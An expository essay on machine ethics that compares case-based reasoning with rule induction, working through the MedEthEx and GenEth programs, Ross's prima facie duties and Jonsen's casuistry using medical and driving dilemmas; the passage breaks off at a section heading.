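# Case-based reasoning and rule induction in ethical judgement

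## Settled cases, precedents and principles

Case-based reasoning and rule induction are two ways of using old problems to decide a new one. Someone who reasons from cases looks for an earlier problem that resembles the new one and reuses its solution, with changes if needed. Someone who uses rule induction works out a general rule that fits the earlier problems and then applies it to the new one. Both terms come from computer science, but lawyers, doctors, priests and moral philosophers used both methods long before computers existed, and they have disagreed about which gives better grounds for a moral judgement.

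In one dilemma from medical ethics, a competent adult patient has refused a useful treatment that a nurse recommended. The nurse can accept the refusal as final or try once more to change the patient's mind. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe a case of this kind in which they think the right answer is clear. A man refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicines. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure his infection, which will probably kill him if untreated. The nurse should accept his decision because, although death is a severe harm, the decision is fully his own and concerns his own body.

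Now suppose a woman with an infected foot refuses the same antibiotic. Without it she will probably lose two toes. She once saw a cousin react badly to a different drug. The nurse has explained that the two drugs are unrelated, but the woman is still frightened.

A nurse who reasons from cases will think of the religious refusal first, because the drug, the illness and the serious harm all match. But the earlier verdict rested mostly on the reason for refusing, which is different here. So he looks further and remembers a man who refused a life-saving injection because he was terrified of needles, and whom the staff rightly asked again. That man's reason is closer to the woman's, so the nurse asks her again too.

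Another nurse has thought about both of those cases and about a third, in which a frightened patient refused a cream for a mild itch and the staff rightly accepted the refusal. All three cases fit the rule that staff should try again if a refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would probably lead to harm, and should otherwise accept it. The woman's fear makes her refusal less than fully autonomous, and losing toes is a harm, so this nurse also tries again. He can decide this without thinking of needles or of anyone else's infection.

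The two nurses agree here because both know a good range of cases. A nurse who knew only the religious refusal might have applied the same verdict and left the woman alone. One who had never met the patient with the itch might have adopted a simpler rule, "try again whenever the refusal is not fully autonomous", and would then have pestered people over minor matters.

### Features, duties and principles

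A *case* is a description of a situation and the actions open to the agent. A settled case also includes a verdict on which action is better, and it becomes a *precedent* when someone uses it as a reason for deciding a later case the same way. For example, the case of the man who feared needles is a precedent for the case of the woman with the infected foot.

An *ethically relevant feature* is an aspect of an action that counts for or against it, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. The brand of the antibiotic is not ethically relevant, because it counts neither for nor against any action. Deciding whether a relevant feature is present can take some work. For a patient's decision to be fully autonomous, Anderson and colleagues require that the patient understand the illness and the likely results of going without treatment. They also require that the decision be sufficiently free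 of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that will probably change with time. The religious refuser's decision meets all these requirements, but the decision of the woman with the infected foot does not, because irrational fear influences it.

Moral philosophers often put the same material in terms of duties. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, held that people have several basic duties, none of them absolute. He called them *prima facie duties*: each holds unless a weightier one outweighs it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is binding, but less so than the duty to help someone who has collapsed in the street. Ross's list has seven entries:

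- fidelity: keep promises and agreements;
- reparation: make up for wrongs done;
- gratitude: return favours;
- justice: treat people as they deserve;
- beneficence: bring about as much good as possible;
- non-maleficence: cause as little harm as possible;
- self-improvement: develop one's own talents.

Ross allowed that others might alter his list of prima facie duties. He gave no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties beyond advising people to use their intuition, and Anderson and colleagues regard this as a serious gap. They want an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they think Ross's theory can fail on every count. Their charge of inconsistency is weak. A prima facie duty only gives a reason for or against an action, so two duties can conflict without making the action both right and wrong. Their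 complaint about completeness is harder to answer. A nurse who knows that she has a duty to prevent harm and a duty to respect autonomy still does not know whether to go back into the room. She can also choose whichever course she prefers and afterwards declare the duty on that side the weightier one.

From here on, a *principle* is a general statement of which combinations of features or duties make one action better than another. The nurse's sentence about autonomy and harm is an example. Writers on medical ethics use the word more loosely and call respect for autonomy a principle by itself. Here, respect for autonomy is a duty, and a principle must specify which action is better when that duty conflicts with another.

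### Working from cases and working from a rule

Computer scientists usually divide case-based reasoning into four steps. The reasoner first *retrieves* from memory one or more settled cases that bear on the new problem, then *reuses* the old solution, adapting it where the new situation differs. The reasoner then *revises* the proposed solution after trying it out, and finally *retains* the new case for later use. Roger Schank and his students at Yale built the earliest such programs in the early 1980s, and engineers later used the method for jobs such as arranging aircraft parts in an industrial oven.

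Three of the steps carry over easily to the hospital. The nurse retrieves the case of the needles, reuses its verdict, and will remember the woman's case when the next frightened patient comes along. Revision is harder to carry over. When parts come out of an oven badly cured, the engineer knows that the layout was wrong. The woman may refuse again and lose two toes, or relent and recover, but neither outcome would show whether asking her again was right. The check on a moral verdict is usually another moral judgement, such as a colleague's objection or a further case in which the same reasoning leads to an unacceptable conclusion.

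*Rule induction* differs from case-based reasoning mainly in when it generalises. Before it is given a new problem, a program that induces rules searches a set of settled cases for a general statement that fits them all. It then decides new cases by checking whether they meet the rule's conditions. A case-based reasoner waits until the new problem arrives and generalises only as far as that problem requires. When the nurse treats the woman like the man who feared needles, he assumes that fear of an injection and fear of a tablet are alike in the ways that matter to the decision, but he takes no position on patients who are drunk or short of money.

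Waiting until a new case arises to decide how earlier cases apply to it helps when cases are detailed and nobody can foresee which details will matter. The advantage of making a rule in advance is that other people can read it and object to it before anyone acts on it. Both advantages apply to human reasoning as well as to machines, and people had argued about them for centuries before Schank.

### Where the dispute comes from

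*Casuistry*, the tradition of settling moral problems by comparison with paradigm cases, was at its height between about 1550 and 1650, when Jesuit confessors relied on it. Blaise Pascal attacked them in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57 for using clever distinctions to treat wealthy sinners leniently, and the word has suggested sophistry ever since. The method came back into favour in the later twentieth century, above all in medical ethics, and its defenders included Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin. Casuistry always involved rules as well as cases. The confessors had church law and moral theology to draw on, and much of their skill lay in deciding how a general rule applied to an awkward situation.

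Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States must work from precedent. Once a court has ruled on one set of facts, later courts have a reason to rule the same way on similar facts, even if they would have decided the first case differently. Legal theorists have therefore thought harder than most moral philosophers about exactly what an earlier decision commits anyone to.

Medical ethics turned largely to principles rather than cases. In the 1970s an American commission on research with human subjects based its Belmont Report on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which listed four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Their approach became dominant in health care. The critics K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected that the four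 principles come from rival moral theories and have no systematic relation to one another, so they often lead to conflicting conclusions, which is much the same problem that Ross left unresolved.

Researchers in machine ethics took up the problem in the 2000s. The field studies how machines should behave towards people and other machines, and how to build them to behave that way. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) trace it back to Michael and Susan Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, and to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. The Andersons adopted Beauchamp and Childress's list of principles because it was short and had no decision procedure, and they hoped to learn one from settled cases. They also expected ethicists to agree more in medicine than in other fields. This expectation proved only partly right for refusals of treatment. When five ethicists later judged four kinds of dilemma,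 their answers differed most from the program's on the refusal dilemma.

Case-based programs also date from the beginning of machine ethics, but they have fallen out of use. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, call the approach "noticeably outdated" and attribute this to the rise of machine learning, which also works from examples and handles large numbers of them better. The decline in use does not settle whether comparing cases is a good way to reach a moral verdict.

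Surveys of the field classify case-based reasoning differently. A common scheme separates "top-down" systems, in which programmers apply existing moral knowledge, from "bottom-up" systems, which learn from examples. Zhong and colleagues list case-based reasoning as bottom-up, while Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, name it alongside logic as a typical top-down technique. Both classifications have some justification, because a store of precedents consists of examples and is also moral knowledge that somebody has already approved.

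### The Andersons' claim

Anderson and Anderson (2014) object to case-based reasoning in *GenEth*, which presents a program that learns principles from cases on which ethicists agree. They are looking for the "distilled core of ethical decision making", by which they mean "what, precisely, is ethically relevant and how do these entities relate". The entities are the ethically relevant features, and the principles are the relations among them. They write that "case-based reasoning would not produce the distillation we are seeking".

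They give no argument for this. The sentence comes in a passage defending their decision to represent each case as a plain list of numbers, where they cite case-based reasoning as an example of a more elaborate representation that would not help. They do give an argument in the next sentence, when they turn to predicate logic, a richer formal language. There they explain why two known weaknesses of simple attribute lists are not a problem for their program.

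The rest of the paper makes it fairly clear what a distillation would contain. It would leave out time and probability, for instance. How likely a harm is, and when it will come, affects the value that a feature has in a given case, but the Andersons do not count likelihood as a feature in its own right. A distillation would also be short. Early in the paper, the Andersons say that nobody could write out which action is better for every pair in a large set of actions, but that a rule can do this because the answer depends on a much smaller set of features. This is the nearest thing in the paper to a reason for the claim, but it counts only against an exhaustive list of verdicts. A case-based reasoner does not need such a list, because she keeps a limited stock of cases and extends it by comparison.

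The claim can mean two things. On the modest reading, a case-based reasoner ends up with a verdict and a larger collection of cases, but never with a general statement of what matters and how. This is true, or nearly so, because none of the four steps involves producing such a statement. But it is not much of an objection to case-based reasoning, since a method can be useful without producing general statements.

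The stronger claim is that moral decision-making has a core of this kind and that someone who only compares cases will miss it. This requires that the relations among features be regular enough for a rule of manageable length to capture them, and that comparison leave those relations unstated even when the person comparing is careful and writes down her reasons for every match she accepts or rejects. Either condition might fail. The Andersons plainly believe the relations are regular enough, since they write that principles seem fully representable in their format, but one program's success with a handful of cases is weak evidence for so general a belief.

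### Three questions that people run together

Psychologists study how people judge, moral philosophers study what justifies a judgement, and engineers study how to build a system that judges. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Zhong and colleagues capture part of the difference by separating descriptive ethics, the study of how people behave and judge, from normative ethics, the study of how they ought to. A nurse may decide in a second because the woman's face reminds him of the man with the needles, then defend the decision at the ward meeting with a principle about autonomy and harm. The resemblance explains how he decided, but the strength of his defence depends on the principle and the facts. A hospital could build a program that advises nurses by reasoning from cases or from principles, regardless of how he reached his decision.

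The engineer's question depends on the philosopher's at one point, because whoever builds a judging system has to decide what counts as a correct output. Tolmeijer and colleagues compare this with teaching a machine to recognise animals. Whether a picture shows a giraffe is a matter of fact, and that fact settles whether the machine got it right. But people dispute whether moral questions have objective answers, and even those who think they do find the answers harder to establish.

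The Andersons are concerned with justification and construction. Their three stated aims in 2006 were to prevent harmful behaviour by increasingly independent machines, to make ethical theory more precise, and to find a procedure for handling conflicting duties. None of these aims is to explain how people think. An experiment showing that most people judge by remembered cases would therefore not refute the claim about distillation, and the decline of case-based programs does not support it.

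The Andersons' program learns its principles from ethicists' verdicts, and the Andersons also test those principles against ethicists' verdicts. The psychology of ethical judgement therefore still bears on their evidence. If the ethicists reach their verdicts by comparing cases, a principle that fits those verdicts is partly a summary of case-based reasoning the ethicists have already done.

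## How rule induction turns cases into a principle

The hospital examples with refusing patients come from work on MedEthEx, a program that learns when a nurse should accept a refusal and when she should try again. Anderson and colleagues gave it four settled cases, and it produced from them a rule that decides all 18 possible cases of the dilemma. GenEth, developed some years later, learns in much the same way but starts without a list of duties. Both programs are simple enough to work through by hand.

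### Four refusals and a rule

MedEthEx scores each action on three duties: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In the case of the religious refusal, accepting the man's decision scores −2, −2 and +2, and trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. The autonomy score never falls below −1 because the nurse asks again but never forces treatment on anyone.

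The program learns from *duty differentials*, which measure how much better or worse one action does than another on a single duty. For the religious refusal, subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one gives −4, −4 and 3. In a refusal, the harm at stake and the loss of benefit can each be nil, moderate or severe, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. They took the right answers from the work of two medical ethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the ethicist on their own team.

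| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a deadly infection, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has persuaded himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
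| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

For each case the program also made a mirror image with the two actions swapped, as an example of a wrong preference. It then looked for a set of clauses that covers all four cases and none of the mirror images. The technique is *inductive logic programming*, a branch of machine learning that produces rules in formal logic. Under the rule it found, one action is better than another if its differentials meet any one of these clauses:

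- at least 3 on autonomy;
- at least −1 on non-maleficence, −3 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy;
- at least 1 on non-maleficence and −2 on autonomy;
- at least 3 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy.

In ordinary language, a nurse should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or the loss of a large benefit. She therefore accepts the refusal in the nine cases where the decision is fully the patient's own. Of the other nine, she tries again in the six that involve harm and in one more where there is no harm but a large benefit would be lost. She accepts the refusal in the remaining two, where there is no harm and little or no benefit to lose.

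Each clause generalises one training case, but some generalise further than others. The bounds of the autonomy clause are exactly the differentials of the religious refusal, so it covers only cases at least as strong on every duty. The clause derived from the false rumour would still hold if autonomy counted slightly against the action, although nothing in that case supports this. Anderson and colleagues call such extensions "somewhat speculative" and plan to withdraw them when a contrary case appears.

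None of the four training cases combines moderate harm with no loss of benefit, since the cancer patient stands to lose on both counts. The program's guess for such cases was that harm alone is enough to justify trying again, which matches the ethicists' verdicts. Anderson and colleagues take this as support for Ross's view that non-maleficence is weightier than beneficence. But the program got that ranking from the ethicists' verdicts, in which a small loss of benefit did not justify a second attempt but a small loss combined with some harm did. It made their ranking explicit without giving an independent reason to accept it.

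### Adding up the duties

A simpler program would multiply each duty's score by a fixed weight and add the results. Anderson and colleagues had already built a similar program, Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It scores the pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person from −2 to 2, multiplies each score by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and recommends the action with the highest total. They abandoned its utilitarian theory because it can approve of killing one person to save five. They also state that weights are not expressive enough to combine several duties, and cite an earlier paper for the reason.

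The four training cases are enough for a proof. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The weighted sum has to come out positive for the better action in every case:

- religious refusal: 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*);
- false rumour: *a* > *b*;
- chemotherapy: *n* + *b* > *a*;
- facial surgery: 2*b* > *a*.

The chemotherapy case makes 4(*n* + *b*) greater than 4*a*, so the religious refusal requires 3*a* > 4*a*, which is true only if *a* is negative. The rumour and the surgery together require 2*b* > *b*, so *b* is positive. Since *a* is larger than *b*, *a* must be positive too. It cannot be both, so no set of weights can meet all four conditions.

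No weighted sum of duties fits even the cases MedEthEx was trained on. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) are therefore wrong when they write, in their survey of logic-based systems, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, that MedEthEx computes such a sum for each action and chooses the action with the greatest sum.

However, the proof depends on the scale, so it is weaker evidence against weights than it looks. Respecting a fully autonomous decision scores +2 and respecting a doubtful one scores +1, but nobody measured that difference. If respecting a fully autonomous decision scored +8 instead, the weights 4, 2 and 3 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. In their verdicts, the ethicists treated respecting a decision as much more important once it was fully the patient's own. Clauses can express that jump without anyone having to choose its size, which is convenient, but this does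 not show that duties cannot be weighed.

### From two actions to a list of numbers

GenEth keeps the differentials and the clauses and drops the fixed duties. Anderson and Anderson build its representation up in five steps. A feature, such as harm, is a whole number for how far it is present in an action or absent from it. Each feature brings with it a duty either to minimise it or to maximise it. An action is a list of numbers, one for each duty, and a case is the list of differentials between two actions. A principle is a set of clauses, each giving the lowest differential it will tolerate on each duty:

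p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here p(a₁, a₂) means that action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂, Δdᵢ is the differential on duty i, and vᵢ,ⱼ is the lower bound for that duty in clause j. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

The example is a car that can take control from its driver. Five duties matter: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and preventing harm to people. The lists below use this order.

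| Case | Situation | Take control | Do not take control | Better action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
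| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4 | A bale of hay is ahead, another vehicle is close behind, there is no room to change lanes, and the driver starts to brake | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
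| 6 | A person is ahead, there is no room to change lanes, and the driver has not braked | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

Some of the scores are odd. Failing to act scores −2 on harm when the danger is a vehicle running into the back of the car, but only −1 when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Hitting the pedestrian does not count as a collision. None of this affects these six cases, because the verdicts are right on any sensible scoring, but the program cannot detect a strange score because the lists are its only input.

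### The search, step by step

GenEth starts from the most general principle, under which every action is preferable to every other, and tightens it only as far as needed to fit the cases. For Case 1, the ethicist enters three features: collision, lane and autonomy. Each score lies between −1 and 1, so each differential lies between −2 and 2. The case becomes (0, 0, 2), and its mirror image becomes (0, 0, −2). The most general principle has a single clause, (−2, −2, −2), which excludes nothing.

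The program then raises the lower bounds until the mirror image no longer passes. Raising the bound on autonomy by one step is enough. The clause is now (−2, −2, −1), so an action is preferable unless it does worse on autonomy by 2. This rule is very permissive, but a single case gives no reason for a stricter one.

Case 2 adds (0, 2, −2) and its mirror image (0, −2, 2). The program goes back to (−2, −2, −2) and raises the bounds again. It has to set the bounds on lane and autonomy at −1 to exclude both mirror images. The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), still covers Case 1 but not Case 2, in which the better action does worse on autonomy by 2. So the program starts a second clause at (−2, −2, −2) and looks for a bound that covers Case 2 but neither mirror image. The mirror image of Case 1 scores 0 on lane, so the bound on lane has to go up to 1. After two cases, the principle is (−2, −1,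 −1) or (−2, 1, −2). An action is preferable if it is at most 1 point worse on each of lane-keeping and autonomy, or if it is better on lane-keeping, regardless of its other scores.

Case 3 brings in speed and harm as new features, but the principle already covers the trip to the hospital and stays as it is. Case 4 needs a wider range of scores and a clause about collisions. After all six cases, GenEth arrives at five clauses:

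| Clause | Conditions on the differentials | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| 2 | collision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| 3 | harm ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| 5 | lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1 | 1 |

"Harm" here means the duty to prevent harm, so a positive differential means that the action prevents more harm. The Andersons' text assigns Case 1 to clause 4 and Case 5 to clause 5, but by the bounds they print, Case 1 meets clause 5 and Case 5 meets clause 4. Case 1 cannot meet clause 4 because its speed differential is 0, and Case 5 cannot meet clause 5 because the better action does worse on autonomy by 2, which that clause does not allow. This looks like a numbering slip, and the principle still covers all six training cases and none of their mirror images, as the Andersons claim.

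They sum up the principle by saying that a car should stay in its lane, that collisions and harm to people should be avoided, and that speeding should be prevented unless the driver may be trying to save a life. This is a reasonable summary of the six cases, but the clauses apply well beyond them. In Case 5 the driver is far over the limit and the speed differential is 4, yet clause 4 requires only 1, because a bound of 1 was enough to exclude the mirror images. If a driver were only slightly over the limit, with speed scores of 1 and −1 as in the hospital case, the car would take over from her as well. That may be right, but the verdict on the reckless driver gives little reason to think so. The program extended that verdict to her because no case ruled it out.

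### Who finds the features

Raising the bounds works out how the features relate, but GenEth gets the features themselves through a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson describe this dialogue most fully in an earlier paper on the program, from 2013. They wanted to see whether GenEth could rediscover the MedEthEx rule without being given the duties beforehand. The dilemma this time was whether a system that reminds patients to take their medicine should notify an overseer when a patient refuses.

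The ethicist's first case is a patient who will be harmed without the medicine. Notifying is right, and the program infers a duty to minimise harm. In the next case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and notifying is wrong. Because not notifying forgoes this benefit, the program proposes a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and it becomes a duty to maximise benefit. Now no duty on the list favours not notifying. The program assumes that at least one must, so it prompts the ethicist for a missing feature, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

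In the next case, the medicine would bring considerable benefit, and notifying is right. This case has the same scores as the one about comfort but the opposite verdict. The program reports a contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale. The ethicist widens the scale for benefit to run from −2 to 2, and the resulting principle gives the same answers as the one from 2006. In a final case, the patient does not respond to the reminder. The scores again match those of an earlier case with the opposite verdict, and the ethicist resolves the conflict by adding a duty to maximise interaction.

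The program usefully catches inconsistencies that a person could easily miss and makes the ethicist resolve them before moving on. But every feature comes from the ethicist, who has to say what distinguishes two cases whose descriptions seem alike, and this is the main skill in reasoning from cases. The program's rediscovery of the rule is also modest, because the same researchers already knew it when they chose the cases.

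### Does the principle put actions in order?

Because a car may have more than two options, the Andersons want a principle that can sort a list of actions from best to worst, with equally good actions grouped together. This works only if the preference relation is *transitive*, meaning that if one action is preferable to a second and the second to a third, the first is preferable to the third. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues said it was unclear whether the relations between duties are transitive. By 2013 Anderson and Anderson were stating that the relation is transitive. The 2014 paper says that a principle can be used to define a transitive relation, and *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) repeats this alongside the same six cases.

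The five-clause principle is not transitive. The calculation that follows is not in any of these papers, but anyone can check it against the printed bounds. Suppose the car ahead has stopped suddenly and three actions are open:

- x: stay in lane without braking, hit the car and injure someone, (−1, 1, 0, 0, −1);
- y: swerve out of the lane and miss everything, (1, −1, 0, 0, 1);
- z: stay in lane and brake, so that the cars touch but nobody is hurt, (−1, 1, 0, 0, 1).

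Subtracting y from x gives (−2, 2, 0, 0, −2). The lane differential is 2, which satisfies clause 1, so x is preferable to y. Subtracting z from y gives (2, −2, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies clause 2, so y is preferable to z. Transitivity requires x to be preferable to z, but x minus z is (0, 0, 0, 0, −2), which satisfies none of the five clauses. Instead, z is preferable to x by clause 3, so the preferences among the three actions are circular.

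The comparison of x with y is alarming by itself, since it ranks injuring someone above leaving the lane. The principle also ranks y above x, because y prevents a collision that x does not. Even if such two-way results count as ties, the actions do not fall into ordered groups of equals, because x ties with y and y ties with z, but z is plainly better than x. A program that sorted them could put a different action on top depending on which pair it compared first.

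The immediate cause is that staying in lane never conflicts with preventing a collision or an injury in the six training cases, so nothing made the program limit clause 1. If an ethicist entered "swerve rather than hit someone" as a seventh case, the program would have to limit that clause. The Andersons admit that their principle rests on few cases and does not cover everything such a car might have to do, and they expect more cases to refine it.

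More cases would not fix every problem, because some come from the form of the clauses. Clause 5 tolerates a differential of −1 on preventing harm, so it can allow small losses that add up to a loss it does not allow. Suppose three actions are alike except that they score −1, 0 and 1 on this duty. Under clause 5, the action at −1 is preferable to the one at 0, and the one at 0 is preferable to the one at 1, but the action at −1 is not preferable to the one at 1, because the differential is −2. In 2013, Anderson and Anderson noticed a related problem in an example with a single duty, where a bound of −1 also lets ties through, and they raised the bound to 1. They did not make the same correction to the driving principle, where clause 5 makes every action preferable to itself.

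Transitivity does not matter for the choice the six cases describe, between taking control and leaving the driver alone. It does matter if the core of ethical decision-making includes an ordering of actions. A principle that fits every settled case may still fail to give a consistent ordering, so somebody has to check separately whether each learned principle does.

### What five ethicists made of the answers

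Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. In the Andersons' version, the program does well if its answers to ethical dilemmas match those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The paper reports 28 questions for each of the four areas, but its total of 140 answers from five people means there were 28 questions altogether.

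The five ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%. One was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. Of the other four, two disagreed with the program on three questions each, one on four and one on seven. A majority agreed with the program on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17 of the 28.

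About 60% of the questions were cases on which the program had been trained. The driving questions, for instance, were the six cases from the table and two new ones, about a driver slightly over the speed limit and a driver braking for a bale of hay with nobody behind. On a training case the program always returns the verdict it was given, so an ethicist who agrees with the program is agreeing with whoever supplied that verdict. Such agreement is some evidence that the original verdicts were widely shared, but it does not show how well the principle generalises. Only about 11 questions test generalisation, and the Andersons do not report separate totals for them.

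The Andersons did not test a case-based system alongside GenEth, so their result does not show that a principle does better than the cases it was derived from. A program that copied the verdict of the most similar stored case would have given the same answers as GenEth on every training question. A fairer trial would have compared the two on the new questions, the only ones where their answers could have differed.

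They believe that rewording the questions to make the ethical features more obvious would raise agreement, and it probably would. But spotting the relevant features in an ordinary description is a large part of moral judgement, so a test that points them out to the ethicists measures less of that judgement.

### Why logic, and what came later

The Andersons use logic rather than a statistical method to learn rules, partly because agreed verdicts in ethics are scarce and statistical methods usually need many examples. People also have to be able to read the result. A support vector machine, which separates two classes of example by drawing a boundary between them, can handle duties that do not simply add together, but the Andersons put its power to explain a decision at "next to nil". Researchers can extract rules from such a machine afterwards, but those rules may overlap or leave gaps, and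 the extraction may use up training cases that the Andersons cannot spare.

Their case against decision trees is weaker. A decision tree sorts examples through a series of questions, and its branches can be read as a rule. They grant that the method seems more rigorous than their own, but report that a tree built from the driving cases gives a rule that is harder to read and covers fewer new cases. Covering more new cases is an advantage only if the extra verdicts are right. GenEth's principle would be better if it did not cover the driver who stays in her lane and injures someone.

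In 2006 Anderson and colleagues also valued logic for its ability to express unusual relations between duties and draw on background knowledge. The later program makes little use of that ability, since its clauses only set lower bounds on a list of numbers.

Dyoub and colleagues would use more of the language. They recommend inductive logic programming for much the same reasons as the Andersons, namely that examples are scarce and results need to be readable. They add that it can learn relations between the parts of a situation, while ordinary statistical learners handle only lists of attributes. Whether a promise binds someone, for example, depends on who made it and to whom, and a single score for fidelity leaves that out. In their hybrid proposal, programmers write what they already know as logical rules that allow exceptions, and the program learns the missing detailed rules from cases.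 They argue that codes of ethics are too abstract to apply directly, and that no expert could write out in advance every intermediate rule between the code and a particular situation.

They also claim that a learned rule gives the causes of its conclusion, whereas a statistical learner finds only correlations. The driving principle gives reason to doubt this. Its first clause treats better lane-keeping as a sufficient reason to prefer an action. This fits all six cases, but it is still a pattern in a small sample, and it gives the wrong answer when staying in lane means hitting somebody.

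Another possible response is to stop learning principles from verdicts. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that a system like the Andersons' rests on intuitions, which can conflict. They instead derive principles from formal conditions that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent, and they think this also better explains when autonomy deserves respect. The Andersons can reply that they use only cases on which ethicists agree, and that machines should not be making decisions where ethicists disagree. This reply addresses open disagreement about a case, but it does not help when ethicists agree on each of several cases and the rule that fits them all has consequences that none of the ethicists would accept.

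## How a new case is judged from earlier ones

Casuists trust the verdicts on particular cases more than any rule that fits them, so they reason from the cases without the rule. They then have to explain how a person gets from an old verdict to a new one. In 1991 Albert Jonsen, one of the philosophers who revived casuistry, described a three-part method for ethicists who advise hospitals. He named the parts morphology, taxonomy and kinetics.

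### Jonsen's three steps

In January 1988 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed an anonymous account by a junior doctor on night duty. A nurse had called the doctor to see a 20-year-old woman, named in the account as Debbie, who was dying of ovarian cancer. She was vomiting constantly and struggling to breathe. The doctor had never met her. Debbie said, "Let's get this over with," and the doctor gave her enough morphine to stop her breathing. Physicians and ethicists then argued in the journal about whether this was wrong.

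*Morphology* means setting out what the case consists of. *Casuistry and Clinical Decision Making* (Rubeis and Steger, 2017) lists the circumstances to include, such as the time and place, the people involved, what they did and the medical reasons for it. The ethicist also notes the *maxims*, the short moral rules people use in such a situation. "Do not kill" and "relieve suffering" both apply to Debbie's case, and they conflict. Some of the circumstances are troubling. The doctor was a stranger, Debbie's words could have meant several things, and the doctor did not try a smaller dose first.

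Jonsen compared a case to a painting, with the circumstances in the foreground, the maxims in the middle distance, and law and social custom in the background. The maxims are guidelines that the casuist adjusts to the facts.

*Taxonomy* means placing the case among others of its kind, starting from a *paradigm case*, one so simple that nobody disputes the verdict. For "do not kill", Rubeis and Steger suggest the unprovoked killing of an innocent person. A doctor who poisons a patient for an inheritance is very close to that paradigm. A doctor who gives a fatal dose to a patient she knows well, after months of repeated requests, is further away. A doctor who gives morphine for pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life, is further still. The furthest is a doctor who switches off a ventilator because a clear-headed patient has asked her to, and most people agree that she acts rightly.

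Debbie's doctor expected the dose to kill her and had far less evidence of her wishes than a doctor who had listened to a patient for months. Her case is therefore closer to the paradigm of wrongful killing than to the case of the patient who made repeated requests. An ethicist can conclude from this that Debbie's doctor acted wrongly without deciding whether doctors may ever end a patient's life on request.

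*Kinetics* is the way one case changes how others are judged. Jonsen thought that new circumstances could turn an exceptional case into a paradigm. Switching off a ventilator was once such an exception. Karen Ann Quinlan was permanently unconscious, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed her father to have her ventilator removed. The decision became a standard point of comparison, so people who later asked about removing a feeding tube could compare that with removing Quinlan's ventilator as well as with killing. Two careful casuists may disagree about how much the new circumstances matter, so it is hard to know when a case has become a paradigm.

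Some casuists rely more on rules. Rubeis and Steger note that Baruch Brody draws generalisations from his initial cases and applies those to the new one, rather than comparing the cases directly. This is close to rule induction, except that Brody's generalisations can conflict, and he uses judgement to decide between them.

### Why start from paradigm cases?

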